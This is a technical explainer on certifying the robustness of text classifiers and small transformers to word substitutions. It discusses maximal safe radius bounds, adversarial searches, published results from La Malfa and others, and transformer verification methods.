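The search that moves right almost reaches the exact radius. Its upper bound is below the word-only radius of 0.35, so a search over words could not have found it. However, the search ends at a point near (0.8, 0.52) that is not the vector of any word. The bound is therefore valid for the maximal safe radius but not for the word-only radius, and it doesn't show that any word substitution within that distance changes the label.

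We can try to turn the end point into a text by moving to the word nearest to it. From (0.3, 0.02), this leads to the word at distance 0.35, which changes the label. From (0.285, 0.315), it leads to the word at distance 0.45, which also changes the label but is farther from the original than the word at 0.35.

In a sparser embedding, the word nearest to a perturbed point is often the original one. Any point less than halfway to the original word's nearest neighbour rounds back to the original. In BERT-tiny, where the closest tokens are about 0.03 apart, this includes every point within an L-infinity distance of about 0.015. A gradient search can therefore find a label change very close to a text without indicating which word to substitute.

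On small image classifiers, such searches have come close to the exact radius. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) tried six attacks, most of them based on gradients, and random noise. For each image, they took the smallest change found that altered the label and compared its size with the result of an exact solver. With their strongest settings, the average L-infinity distance was 4.1% too high for handwritten digits and 2.2% too high for small colour photographs. A faster set of attacks did about as well.

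These networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, since the exact solver could not handle large ones. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% of digit results and 16% of photograph results for which the solver did not establish the exact distance, and those may have been harder for the attacks too. If gradient searches do as well on text classifiers, most of the gap between their upper bounds and the certified radii exists because the proof underestimates the safe radius, but the image results alone are not enough to show this.

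The errors on images were also regular enough that a simple linear formula predicted the exact distance well. We could use such a formula to correct an upper bound, but the result would be an estimate and might fall below the true radius.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no label change gives no finite upper bound, and it doesn't prove that the text is robust. The gradient search that started at (−0.05, 0.02) found no label change, even though there are negative points at distances just over 0.3. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, describe the same asymmetry for attacks that paraphrase financial sentences. They compare a search over finitely many texts with a continuous model of small paraphrases, and show that the two agree if the texts cover the continuous neighbourhood closely enough. The grid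 in the previous section provides this kind of coverage, but word vectors usually don't, because there are large gaps between them.

When their search found no replacement for a word, La Malfa and colleagues used the embedding diameter, the largest distance possible in the space, as the upper bound. The diameter is a true upper bound only if some point in the space has a different label, because otherwise the radius is infinite.

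The convention also affects averages. If nine out of ten searches find nothing and the tenth finds a label change at 0.4 of the diameter, the average upper bound is 0.94 of the diameter, which mostly reflects how often the search failed. La Malfa and colleagues also report the average over successful searches alone, but this leaves out the words that may be the most robust.

### A word between the bounds

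La Malfa and colleagues illustrate the two bounds with possible replacements for "strange". "Odd" lies within the lower bound, so the proof guarantees that the label stays the same. "Timeless" lies between the bounds, so we can't tell from its distance alone whether it changes the label.

Running the network once on a particular text shows whether its label changes. If it does, the distance to that text becomes the new upper bound. If it doesn't, neither bound moves. In the two-ReLU example, the bounds are 0.2 and 0.45. Substituting the word at distance 0.35 changes the label, so the upper bound falls to 0.35. Substituting the word at distance 0.4 leaves the label unchanged, but this doesn't show whether other points at the same distance would change it.

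A word beyond the upper bound may also leave the label unchanged, because the bound shows only that at least one point at that distance has a different label.

If only one word may change and we have tested the whole vocabulary, we know the label for every possible substitution, including those between the bounds. The only undecided points are then those between the bounds in the embedding space that don't correspond to any word. If several words may change, we can still check any particular combination, but there are usually far too many to check them all.

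## What have measurements on text classifiers shown?

In 2020, La Malfa and colleagues bounded the maximal safe radius of film reviews and news items for more than 20 convolutional networks and LSTMs. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the results are mostly of historical interest. They are still useful for learning how to interpret an average radius, because several published trends look different once we work out what the averages contain.

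### The experiments

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Average length in words | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | film reviews | 2 | 231 | 100 |
| AG News | news items | 4 | 37 | 49 |
| SST | short film reviews | 2 | 17 | 25 |
| NEWS | short news items | 7 | 17 | 14 |

La Malfa and colleagues cut longer texts to the length in the last column and padded shorter ones. They compared three families of embeddings with between 5 and 100 dimensions. GloVe and GloVeTwitter, which applies the same method to tweets, are pretrained. The third family, which they call Keras after the software library that provides it, is trained along with the classifier. It captures whether a word is positive or negative, but not the word's full meaning.

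Most results are averages over 100 texts per dataset and over every position in each text. For SST there are about 2,500 measurements, or 25 positions per text, but SST reviews have only 17 words on average. The averages therefore seem to include padding, and about a third of the SST measurements may not concern a word. The main results table also doesn't show which rows come from convolutional networks and which from LSTMs.

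### Normalised radii

An L2 distance of 0.5 is a larger fraction of the diagonal of a 5-dimensional unit box than of a 100-dimensional one. The normalised radius is therefore the radius divided by the embedding diameter, which is the distance between opposite corners of the box. This diameter is √d for one word with d coordinates and √(kd) for k words. With 50 dimensions per word, it is 7.07 for one word and 15.8 for five. In the L-infinity norm the diameter is always 1, so normalising doesn't change the radius.

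La Malfa and colleagues proved lower bounds on the maximal safe radius for words in IMDB reviews, using the 10-dimensional Keras embedding, whose diameter is 3.16. The bounds averaged 2.13, with a standard deviation of 1.26. For some words, the bound exceeded the diameter, so replacing one of those words with any other word in the vocabulary cannot change the label. Such a bound covers all 88,586 other words and every point between them. Testing those 88,586 words directly would take about a second at the speed assumed earlier.

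The threshold is also stricter than necessary. For a word at the centre of the box, the farthest point is half a diameter away, so a lower bound above half the diameter would cover every replacement. The paper's formal definition measures the diameter from the text itself, but the published tables use √d.

### More dimensions, smaller bounds

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that networks with small embeddings are more robust. The table shows their average lower bounds for changes to a single word with Keras embeddings. The bounds for SST and IMDB are normalised L2 values, and those for AG News are L-infinity values.

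| Dimensions | SST bound | SST accuracy | IMDB bound | IMDB accuracy | AG News bound | AG News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.278 | 75.0% | 0.607 | 78.9% | 0.072 | 41.4% |
| 10 | 0.141 | 75.6% | 0.675 | 78.8% | 0.026 | 49.1% |
| 25 | 0.023 | 75.7% | 0.247 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 58.5% |
| 50 | 0.004 | 81.1% | 0.056 | 78.0% | 0.015 | 69.2% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 81.8% | 0.031 | 77.8% | 0.011 | 77.9% |

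Every bound falls as the dimension grows, except for a small rise on IMDB between 5 and 10 dimensions. On SST, the normalised bound falls by a factor of about 120. The raw L2 bound falls from 0.623 to 0.023, a factor of 27, and the remaining factor of 4.5 comes from dividing by a larger diameter to normalise it.

Accuracy could explain part of the trend. The output of a network that has learned little may depend only weakly on its input, which enlarges the radius. On AG News, the 5-dimensional network has the largest bound, but this is not a reason to prefer it, because it labels only 41.4% of the texts correctly. Random guessing among the four classes would get 25%.

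Accuracy does not account for the whole fall in the bound. On IMDB, the bound falls by a factor of 20 while accuracy barely changes. On SST, the bound falls by a factor of 12 from 5 to 25 dimensions while accuracy is almost constant. A more accurate network can also have a larger bound. With 50-dimensional vectors, the AG News network reaches 89.2% accuracy and a bound of 0.040 using GloVe, compared with 69.2% and 0.015 using Keras vectors.

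We would expect some decline from geometry alone. If a linear classifier has the same margin and the same typical weight per coordinate in 5 and in 100 dimensions, its L-infinity radius and normalised L2 radius are both 20 times smaller in 100 dimensions, because there are 20 times as many coordinates to perturb. The measured decline is about this large on IMDB, smaller on AG News (a factor of 6.5), and much larger on SST.

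The proofs probably also get looser. Changing one word can affect up to 9 outputs of each first-layer filter in 5 dimensions and up to 294 in 100 dimensions, and each affected output can add slack. We can't tell from the lower bounds alone how much of the decline is slack and how much is a real fall in the radius.

The figures from La Malfa and colleagues' search for label changes don't support their claim that it confirms the trend. NEWS is the only dataset on which they ran the search for two sizes of the same embedding. When the dimension rose from 50 to 100, the share of words for which the search found a label change fell from 34.0% to 29.1% with GloVe, and from 30.6% to 27.7% with GloVeTwitter. When two to four words could change, the share also fell in five of the six comparisons.

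According to the appendix, the 0.0 listed as the bound for 100-dimensional GloVeTwitter vectors in the published SST comparison is a missing value, not a measured radius of zero.

### What the average upper bound measures

Here, a word is breakable if the search found a replacement that changed the label, and a text is breakable if it contains at least one breakable word. The table shows results for some of the 50-dimensional embeddings.

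| Dataset | Embedding | Breakable texts | Breakable words | Average L2 distance for breakable words | Published normalised upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Keras | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.410 | 0.986 |
| IMDB | GloVe | 39.7% | 5.1% | 0.390 | 0.951 |
| AG News | Keras | 50.0% | 15.6% | 0.396 | 0.852 |
| AG News | GloVe | 22.4% | 10.8% | 0.438 | 0.898 |
| SST | Keras | 52.2% | 19.9% | 0.444 | 0.813 |
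| SST | GloVe | 81.1% | 37.4% | 0.385 | 0.646 |
| NEWS | GloVe | 96.5% | 34.0% | 0.405 | 0.679 |

The last column suggests that an SST review can move almost two-thirds of the way across the embedding space before its label changes. But the average counts every word that the search failed to break as a full diameter. For SST with GloVe, 37.4% of the words are breakable, at an average distance of 0.385, and the other 62.6% count as 1:

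0.374 × 0.385/7.07 + 0.626 = 0.646

The failures therefore contribute 97% of the published average. The same calculation reproduces all 13 averages in the paper to within rounding. (For the two 100-dimensional embeddings it does so only if we divide by 7.07 instead of 10. This looks like a slip, and it changes the result by about 0.005.)

The distances for breakable words are all between 0.31 and 0.44, roughly 4 to 6% of the diameter, so the average upper bound carries almost no information about distance. It is close to 1 minus the share of breakable words, and that share is more useful to report.

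In a fairer comparison of the bounds, the average distance of 0.385 is about 7 times the average lower bound on SST with GloVe, which is 0.053 before normalisation. But that lower bound is averaged over all words, including those the search couldn't break. Breakable words probably have smaller lower bounds than the rest, in which case their gap is wider.

The two bounds can also rank embeddings differently. On SST, the lower bound is larger with GloVe (0.007 of the diameter) than with Keras (0.004), which suggests that the GloVe network is more robust. Yet the search found substitutions that changed the classification for almost twice as many words with GloVe. La Malfa and colleagues used the lower bounds to conclude that Keras embeddings are less robust than GloVe on short texts. That comparison also assumes that a given distance means the same thing in both embeddings.

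### Fragile texts and text length

Breakable words are concentrated in some texts. In IMDB reviews, 5.1% of the words were breakable. If these were spread at random, more than 99% of 100-word reviews would contain at least one, but the search broke only 39.7% of the reviews. On AG News with GloVe, the search broke 22.4% of the texts, and roughly half the words in the broken texts were breakable.

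Three published examples from AG News suggest why. The confidence here is the probability that the network gives to its label.

| Start of the news item | Label | Confidence | Breakable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dell exits lowend china consumer pc market" | sci-tech | 0.53 | 47 of 48 |
| "ranked player who has not won a major champ." | sport | 0.75 | 3 of 33 |
| "dutch retailer beats local download market" | sci-tech | 0.86 | 0 of 42 |

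The network was almost undecided about the item on Dell, so replacing the word at nearly any position was enough to change the label. In such a text, a word is not necessarily important just because replacing it changes the label. In the second item, replacing "champ." with "wrestling" changed the label from "sport" to "World", even though wrestling is a sport. La Malfa and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on a few key words.

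They also report that networks trained on long texts are more robust, because their decisions depend on many words instead of a few strongly positive or negative ones. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the average L2 lower bound is 0.133 on IMDB and 0.053 on SST, and the share of breakable words is 5.1% on IMDB and 37.4% on SST. The explanation is plausible and matches the linear example in which a classifier spreads its weight over 25 words.

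The comparison doesn't isolate length, though, because the datasets also differ in style and difficulty, and the IMDB network is less accurate (75.8% against 82.4%). A better test would cut the same reviews to several lengths and train a network on each version.

The amount of searching may also differ between datasets. La Malfa and colleagues do not say when they used a limit of 1,000 candidates per word and when they used 10,000. The search took about 12 seconds on SST with GloVe but 76 seconds on NEWS, even though NEWS has shorter texts. The NEWS networks may have been slower to run, or the search may have tried more candidates there. If so, the extra candidates account for some of the higher success rate on NEWS.

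### Early words in LSTMs

The lower bounds for LSTMs are smallest for the first words of a text and grow towards the end, but those for convolutional networks show no such pattern. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the effect of changing an early word grows as the LSTM reads on. Ko and colleagues had already found that in LSTMs that read handwritten digits one pen movement at a time, later movements tended to have larger bounds.

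One published example casts doubt on how much the bound depends on the words themselves. In a headline that ends "cancer gel fails in trial", the L2 bound rises from 0.08 at "cancer" to 0.12 at "trial", then from 0.14 to 0.40 across the five padding positions that follow. Padding has no content, so position by itself strongly affects the bound.

This could be a real property of the network, because the last positions have few later steps to influence. It could also come from the proof, because a change to the first word has to pass through a set of bounding planes at every step, while a change to the last word passes through only one set. In the earlier comparison with attacks, POPQORN's bounds were much looser for an LSTM with 14 steps than for one with four. Comparing the search's success at early and late positions would help separate the two explanations, but the published tables do not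 report it by position.

Later work confirmed that the choice of program can matter as much as the network. Du, Ji and colleagues (2021) ran POPQORN and their own program, *Cert-RNN*, on the same plain recurrent network, which classified reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. For each of 1,000 correctly classified reviews, they took the smallest L-infinity bound of any single word. The average was 0.0091 with POPQORN and 0.0207 with Cert-RNN. Because the network was the same, the whole difference comes from Cert-RNN's tighter proof.

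For an LSTM trained on the same reviews, POPQORN needed more than 24 hours for a single word, and Cert-RNN's average bound was 0.0080, lower than for the plain network. Du and colleagues suspect the bound is lower because the LSTM multiplies its gates and states, and the error from bounding each product grows from step to step.

### Changing several words at once

La Malfa and colleagues also let up to five words change. The table shows their results for 50-dimensional GloVe vectors.

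| Words changed | AG News lower bound (L-infinity) | Breakable texts, AG News | Breakable texts, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 22.4% | 81.1% |
| 2 | 0.020 | 31.4% | 89.4% |
| 3 | 0.013 | 33.7% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 0.009 | 37.0% | 97.6% |

With five words, the lower bound is 0.008, close to the single-word bound divided by the number of words. The other embeddings follow nearly the same rule. This is the L-infinity rule for the linear classifier described earlier.

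The paper's main table gives AG News bounds as normalised L2 values, but they match the L-infinity values from the appendix divided by 7.07, so one of the two labels is probably wrong. The L-infinity label fits the figures better, because in the L2 norm the linear rule would divide the bound by the square root of the number of words. If that label is right, the main table divides L-infinity bounds by an L2 diameter, and its AG News bounds are not comparable with those for the other datasets.

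The search results for changing several words are less precise because they come from a random sample of combinations. On IMDB with GloVeTwitter, the share of breakable texts fell from 47.0% with one changed word to 44.1% with two, probably because of the sampling. As more words change, the share rises much faster on some datasets than on others. With Keras vectors on IMDB, four changes broke only 18.2% of the reviews.

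Training can raise the certified bounds. Du and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network to recognise toxic comments while minimising the highest loss that interval bounds permit under small input changes. The average single-word bound doubled from 0.0205 to 0.0416, with no loss of accuracy. Training on examples from gradient-based attacks raised it only to between 0.024 and 0.026. Some of the gain may come from the network being easier to bound rather than more robust, since the training optimises the interval bounds directly.

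Such gains do not carry over when every word can change at once. *RNN-Guard* (2023) tested LSTMs trained with bounds from POPQORN or Cert-RNN on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, allowing every word to move by up to 0.03. The LSTMs trained with POPQORN gave a correct label and a valid certificate for 0.97% of reviews, and those trained with Cert-RNN did so for 0.69%. The paper attributes this to both training methods focusing on changes to one word.

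### Counter-fitted embeddings

Counter-fitting adjusts existing word vectors to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. A safe ball around "good" is then more likely to include "nice" before it reaches "bad". La Malfa and colleagues repeated the AG News measurements with counter-fitted vectors.

| Embedding | Original bound | Counter-fitted bound | Original accuracy | Counter-fitted accuracy |
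|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, 5 dimensions | 0.072 | 0.145 | 41.4% | 46.4% |
| Keras, 10 dimensions | 0.026 | 0.088 | 49.1% | 50.5% |
| Keras, 100 dimensions | 0.011 | 0.015 | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| GloVe, 50 dimensions | 0.040 | 0.043 | 89.2% | 87.9% |
| GloVeTwitter, 50 dimensions | 0.050 | 0.033 | 87.7% | 86.6% |

The paper describes the gain as up to a factor of two, but for the 10-dimensional Keras vectors it is more than a factor of three. The gains are largest for the least accurate networks, whose bounds vary so much between words that the standard deviation is about as large as the average. For the accurate networks the effect is small, and with 50-dimensional GloVeTwitter vectors it is negative. For counter-fitted GloVe vectors with 100 dimensions, the computation was too demanding to give any bound. Counter-fitting also changes what a given distance represents, so a larger bound does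 not by itself show that the network tolerates more synonyms.

### Lower bounds as a measure of a word's importance

If a small change to one word might alter the label, that word may matter to the decision. La Malfa and colleagues therefore used the lower bound on each word's safe radius to measure its importance, where a smaller bound meant a more important word. They compared this measure with LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the network's behaviour near the input. The lower bound accounts for the network's nonlinear behaviour over a whole region, which a linear model can't do, but it takes much more computation.

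Bounds on the maximal safe radius disagreed with LIME in two published examples. In a positive IMDB review, the word "many" had a small bound, but LIME did not mark it as important. The search then found that replacing "many" with "worst" changed the label to negative. In a news item about health, an LSTM had a small bound at a colon, which LIME also did not mark as important.

These examples are weak evidence that the bounds identify important words better than LIME does. "Worst" is such a negative word that it might have changed the label at many other positions. Testing the ranking would require putting the same replacement at positions with large and small bounds and comparing how often the label changes. A small lower bound can also result from a loose proof, and in an LSTM the first words get small bounds partly because of their position.

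The ranking by Ko and colleagues gave more intuitive results. The three words with the smallest bounds included "name" in a question that asks for an entity and "mountain" in one that asks for a location. Matching a reader's intuition doesn't prove that the network relies on those words.

Separate bounds for single words also don't show which words together are enough to fix the label. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) looks for such a set. As long as those words stay fixed, the label cannot change, even if the vectors of all the other words change at once within a chosen region around their original values.

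## Can the radius be bounded for transformers?

La Malfa and colleagues measured convolutional networks and LSTMs, and left networks with attention for later work. Attention is the central operation of transformers, which have since replaced both older designs in most language tasks. The definition of the radius and the search for upper bounds also work for a transformer, as long as the input keeps its length. Lower bounds need new relaxations, which have existed since 2020 but have so far given useful radii only for transformers that are tiny compared with current language models.

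### How one changed word spreads

For each position in the text, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are vectors of weighted sums of that position's numbers. To update a position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with every position's key, which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel. A small ReLU network then processes each position separately.

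If one word changes, its key affects the scores at every other position and its value affects their averages. Every position can therefore vary after one layer, so a transformer soon loses the advantage a convolutional network gets from keeping the other words fixed.

Attention also multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and both factors in each product depend on the input. Shi and colleagues tested transformers with four heads and 256 numbers per position. If the heads share those numbers equally, a 32-word text requires more than 500,000 such products in each layer.

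### Enclosing a product

POPQORN's search for planes would be too slow for this many products, so Shi and colleagues derived a formula instead. Suppose that x lies between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4. Then

2x + y − 2 ≤ xy ≤ 4x + y − 4

We can check both bounds by factoring the gaps. The product minus the lower plane is (x − 1)(y − 2), and the upper plane minus the product is (x − 1)(4 − y). Neither gap can be negative in this box. The same factoring works for any box. If x ranges from a to b and y from c to d, the lower plane is cx + ay − ac and the upper plane is dx + ay − ad.

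The planes touch where x = 1 and are farthest apart where x = 3, with a gap of 4. This largest gap equals the width of the x range times the width of the y range, so halving both ranges cuts it to a quarter. The enclosure is therefore tight for small balls but loosens quickly as the ranges grow from layer to layer. A dot product also adds up the gaps from all its terms.

### Softmax and layer normalisation

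The softmax divides the exponential of one score by the sum of the exponentials of all scores. Suppose a text has two positions, whose scores a and b both lie between 0 and 1. The weight of the first position is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

which lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If we bound the numerator and the denominator separately with intervals, the quotient can be anything from 0.18 to 1.36, although a weight can never exceed 1. The error arises because eᵃ appears in both.

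Shi and colleagues use lines instead of intervals, but they also break the softmax into separate operations. They bound each exponential below by a tangent and above by a chord, add up the bounds, bound the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply using the planes described above. The tangents must stay positive, since otherwise the lower bound on the sum could reach zero and the reciprocal would have no upper bound. A tangent to the exponential curve crosses zero 1 to the left of the point where it touches the curve, so they choose a point less than 1 above the lowest possible score.

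Layer normalisation is harder to bound. At each position, a standard transformer subtracts the mean of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on the squares of their differences from the mean. If a difference could be either positive or negative, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. When this happens for many of the numbers, the bounds allow a standard deviation near zero and therefore a very large quotient.

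Shi and colleagues therefore removed the division from their networks. For one-layer transformers trained on Yelp reviews, this barely changed the accuracy, from 91.7% to 91.5%. The certified L2 radius rose from 0.008 to 0.384, while the word-only radius fell from 15.1 to 0.695, probably because the word vectors in the two networks have different scales. The ratio of the two radii is therefore the better comparison. The certified radius was about 0.05% of the word-only radius with the division and 55% without it. Most later work on certified radii also leaves out the division, so the results apply to a modified design rather than the standard one.

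### Certified radii from 2020 to 2024

The backward substitution that CNN-Cert and POPQORN use is slow for transformers because each position depends on all the others. For a 32-word text, it has to track 1,024 pairs of positions through every attention layer. Shi and colleagues instead compute the bounds forward through attention, as linear functions of the changed words alone, and backward through the other parts. On small one-word tests, their method took about 25 seconds, while a fully backward method took 140 to 181 seconds and gave almost identical radii. A fully forward method took about 13 seconds, but its radii were 16 to 40% smaller.

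The table shows their L2 results for film reviews from SST when one word may change. Each figure is the smallest value over all positions in a review, averaged over ten reviews.

| Layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Word-only radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.418 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.305 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.169 | 0.497 |

Intervals are useless here because each extra layer shrinks the radius by a factor of more than 600. Linear bounds do much better, though less so on Yelp, where they covered only 5% of the word-only radius at three layers. When two words could each move by up to ε, the certified radius for three layers was 0.081 on SST and 0.023 on Yelp. Those tests used shorter texts, so they don't isolate the effect of the second word.

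These bounds also did well as a measure of word importance when judged against people's sentiment ratings. SST includes these ratings for single words, from very negative (0) to very positive (4). In 100 reviews, the words with the smallest certified radii were on average 0.57 points from neutral, compared with 0.47 for the words with the largest gradients and 0.01 for the words with the largest radii. The bounds therefore pick out emotional words, which a sentiment classifier probably relies on, but this comparison doesn't test that reliance directly.

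Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, used zonotopes, which describe each number in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that usually range from −1 to 1. If two numbers contain the same variable, it can cancel when we add them. Their program, DeepT, also lets a group of variables share a limit on its L1 or L2 norm, so it can represent an L2 ball without first enclosing it in a box. They report average radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method.

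That factor depends heavily on the network. In *GaLileo* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues ran both programs on Yelp transformers with 128 numbers per position. The table shows the average L2 radii for one changed word and the running time per word.

| Layers | Shi and colleagues | DeepT |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 (6 s) | 0.194 (24 s) |
| 6 | 0.0056 (27 s) | 0.088 (48 s) |
| 12 | not reported | 0.025 (112 s) |

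DeepT's radius is 1.4 times as large at three layers and about 16 times as large at six. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method of Shi and colleagues to a 12-layer transformer with 512 numbers per position. The average L2 radius on SST was 0.009, and the computation took 71 seconds per word.

Their own program, GaLileo, encloses the softmax in one step instead of breaking it into parts. They report average radii up to 2.9 times those of Shi and colleagues in about the same time. But their formula for the lower plane is not always valid. Suppose there are two positions, with the first score between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 0. The weight of the first position is lowest, at 0.5, when both scores are 0. Raising the first score to 1 increases the weight by 0.231, and so does lowering the second to −1. The formula adds these two gains, so when both scores change it gives a lower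 bound of 0.962, which is above the true weight of 0.881.

Unless the program corrects for this, some of GaLileo's certified radii could be too large. The same doubt applies to its results for several changed words, though these are the most extensive of this period. For a three-layer transformer trained on SST, the reported L2 radius falls from 0.149 with two changed words to 0.047 with five, and each radius takes six to eight seconds to compute.

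### Exact solving with simpler attention

An exact solver has to split a network into manageable cases, and the exponentials in the softmax prevent this. Sparsemax is a piecewise linear alternative. With two scores a and b, it gives the first position a weight of (1 + a − b)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. Liao, Cheng and colleagues used sparsemax in 2023 to write the verification of a transformer as a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, according to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026). The quadratic terms are still necessary because attention multiplies variables together. The method allows exact answers but scales worse than relaxation. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that exact methods in general cannot yet handle transformers the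 size of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018.

### Models certified in 2025 and 2026

Both of these 2026 papers improve the planes that bound a product. In the example above, the upper plane was 4x + y − 4. Another valid upper plane is 2x + 3y − 6, and so is any weighted average of the two, such as 3x + 2y − 5.

| Point | True product | First plane | Second plane | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
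| x = 3, y = 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| x = 1, y = 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

All three planes have the same average gap over the box, so which one gives the best final bound depends on the rest of the network. Both papers therefore give each product its own mixing weight and adjust all the weights by gradient descent to raise the final lower bound on the margin. The bound is sound wherever the search stops, because every mixture is a valid plane.

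Huang and colleagues tested transformers with up to three layers, changing one word in each text. With three layers, their adjustment gave an average L2 radius of 0.142 on Yelp and 0.279 on SST, compared with 0.130 and 0.271 for the planes of Shi and colleagues. Checking a single ball size took up to 100 seconds with the adjustment and up to 21 without it, and each radius required about 15 such checks.

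Liu and colleagues certified transformers of up to six layers, with eight heads and 512 numbers per position, as well as TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. They used the L1 norm and changed one word at a time. The table shows the average time to find a radius on SST, using two graphics processors. The quick rule picks one of the two planes for each product without a search.

| Model | Planes of Shi and colleagues | Quick rule | Adjusted mixture |
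|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.1 s | 1.8 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11 s | 13 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

In the best cases, the adjusted radius was 3.6 times the original for some words in the six-layer networks and about 2.7 times the original for TinyBERT. The gains were small in shallow networks. In a separate test on a three-layer network with a fixed ball, the adjustment raised the lower bound on the margin by only 0.5% on average, and a tighter softmax relaxation raised it by 1.2%.

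These are the largest language models in the two papers, though other groups may have certified larger ones. Based on the stated dimensions, the six-layer transformer has about 9.4 million weights and TinyBERT about 4.6 million, not counting word vectors. The 12-layer transformer from 2024 has about 14 million. The new relaxations have therefore tightened the bounds without extending them to larger models. Leading open-weight language models have hundreds of billions of weights, at least 10,000 times as many.

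Splitting the work across several processors has not closed this gap either. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided verification between two graphics processors because memory often limits the size of the network that can be verified. Dividing both the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds halved peak memory but made the bounds far looser in deeper networks. Dividing only the weights, and reassembling each layer just before using it, gave bounds identical to those from one processor and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide, simple networks.

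The only transformer in their experiments is an image classifier with about 75,000 parameters. Its weights take 0.3 megabytes, but verifying it with branch and bound took about 1,020 megabytes on each processor. Most of the memory in such runs stores adjustable slopes for the relaxed units, and neither of their methods divides these slopes among processors. Dividing the weights of a larger language model would therefore not be enough to make this kind of verification practical.

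### Tokens and the length of the input

La Malfa and colleagues gave each word one vector, so a substitution never changed the length of the input. Modern language models usually work with tokens, and one word can take up several positions. If a model treats "art" as one token but splits "graffiti" into "graff" and "iti", replacing the first "art" in "this is art paying homage to art" turns seven tokens into eight. The two inputs have different numbers of coordinates, so the definition gives no distance between them.

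Padding both texts to the same length makes the distance computable, but it would mostly measure a shift in position. Every token after the substitution moves one place to the right, so we would compare "iti" with "paying" and "paying" with "homage". The distance would be large even if the new word were a perfect synonym.

We can avoid the problem by allowing only replacements with the same number of tokens. If the original word has three tokens, the index set must contain all three positions. A certificate for those positions covers every three-token replacement inside the ball, but not synonyms with fewer or more tokens. How many synonyms this excludes depends on the vocabulary, and the restriction probably matters more for rare words, which tokenisers split more often.

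Edits other than substitutions have the same problem. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that balls around embeddings capture only substitutions, and that a robust language model should also withstand insertions, deletions and swaps of neighbouring words. It names one earlier program, ARC, that can verify robustness to any combination of these edits, but only for recursive networks such as LSTMs.

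The certified language models above are also all classifiers, whereas current language models mostly generate text one token at a time. The definition still applies to a single step if we treat each possible next token as a class. A longer answer has no single margin, and differently worded answers can mean the same thing, so we would first have to decide which changes to the answer count as a change of label.

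### Models available only through an interface

To prove a lower bound, we need the network's weights, because they determine the range of every unit and therefore every line and plane around it. Many companies offer their strongest models only through an interface that accepts and returns text, so outsiders can't certify them with the methods above, however small the models are.

They can still search for substitutions that change its label. But a changed label gives an upper bound only if we know the distance between the two texts in the model's own embedding, which the company usually keeps private too. Measuring the distance in a public embedding such as GloVe would not bound the model's radius, because the two embeddings can place the same words at very different distances.

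Outsiders also can't test points between words, since the interface doesn't accept arbitrary vectors. This rules out gradient searches and DeepAgn, which doesn't need the model's weights but has to choose its own input vectors. Randomised smoothing can give guarantees from a model's outputs alone, but they apply to a modified classifier that combines many runs of the model.

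## Does distance between word vectors measure change of meaning?

We usually want to know whether a network still gives a text the same label when a word is swapped for one with a similar meaning. The maximal safe radius measures distance between word vectors, so it is a good proxy only if words with similar meanings have nearby vectors.

### The case for using distance

A certificate covers every word whose vector lies inside the ball, so nobody has to list the replacements in advance. It covers slang and rare words that a thesaurus might omit. It also covers words added to the vocabulary after the proof, as long as the network and the existing vectors stay the same.

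Distance works best when the embedding and the classifier are trained together. La Malfa and colleagues examined the distances between words with the same sentiment and concluded that, in such embeddings, distance is a reasonable estimate of how similar two words are for the task. An embedding trained on film reviews, for example, may place "hilarious" and "touching" close together because both are praise, even though they mean different things. This is the right kind of similarity for testing whether the label stays the same.

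Using distance to measure change of meaning is also partly circular, because the embedding learns the classifier's mistakes. If an actor's name appears mostly in bad reviews, training may place it near "dull", and the distance between the two words will reflect an accident of the data.

For GloVe, which is trained on general text, La Malfa and colleagues found distance much less informative, especially in high dimensions. They concluded that the radius may stop being effective there unless the method also uses context.

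### Opposites with similar vectors

GloVe gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, and opposites often do. For example, both "good" and "bad" fit into "the movie was ...". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that the nearest GloVe neighbour of "east" is "west", and that the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive" as well as "pricey" and "costly".

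This limits how large a radius should be. If the safe ball around "good" also includes "bad", the classifier gives the same label when one word replaces the other, so it mislabels one of the two texts. Training a sentiment classifier to have larger radii can therefore make it less accurate.

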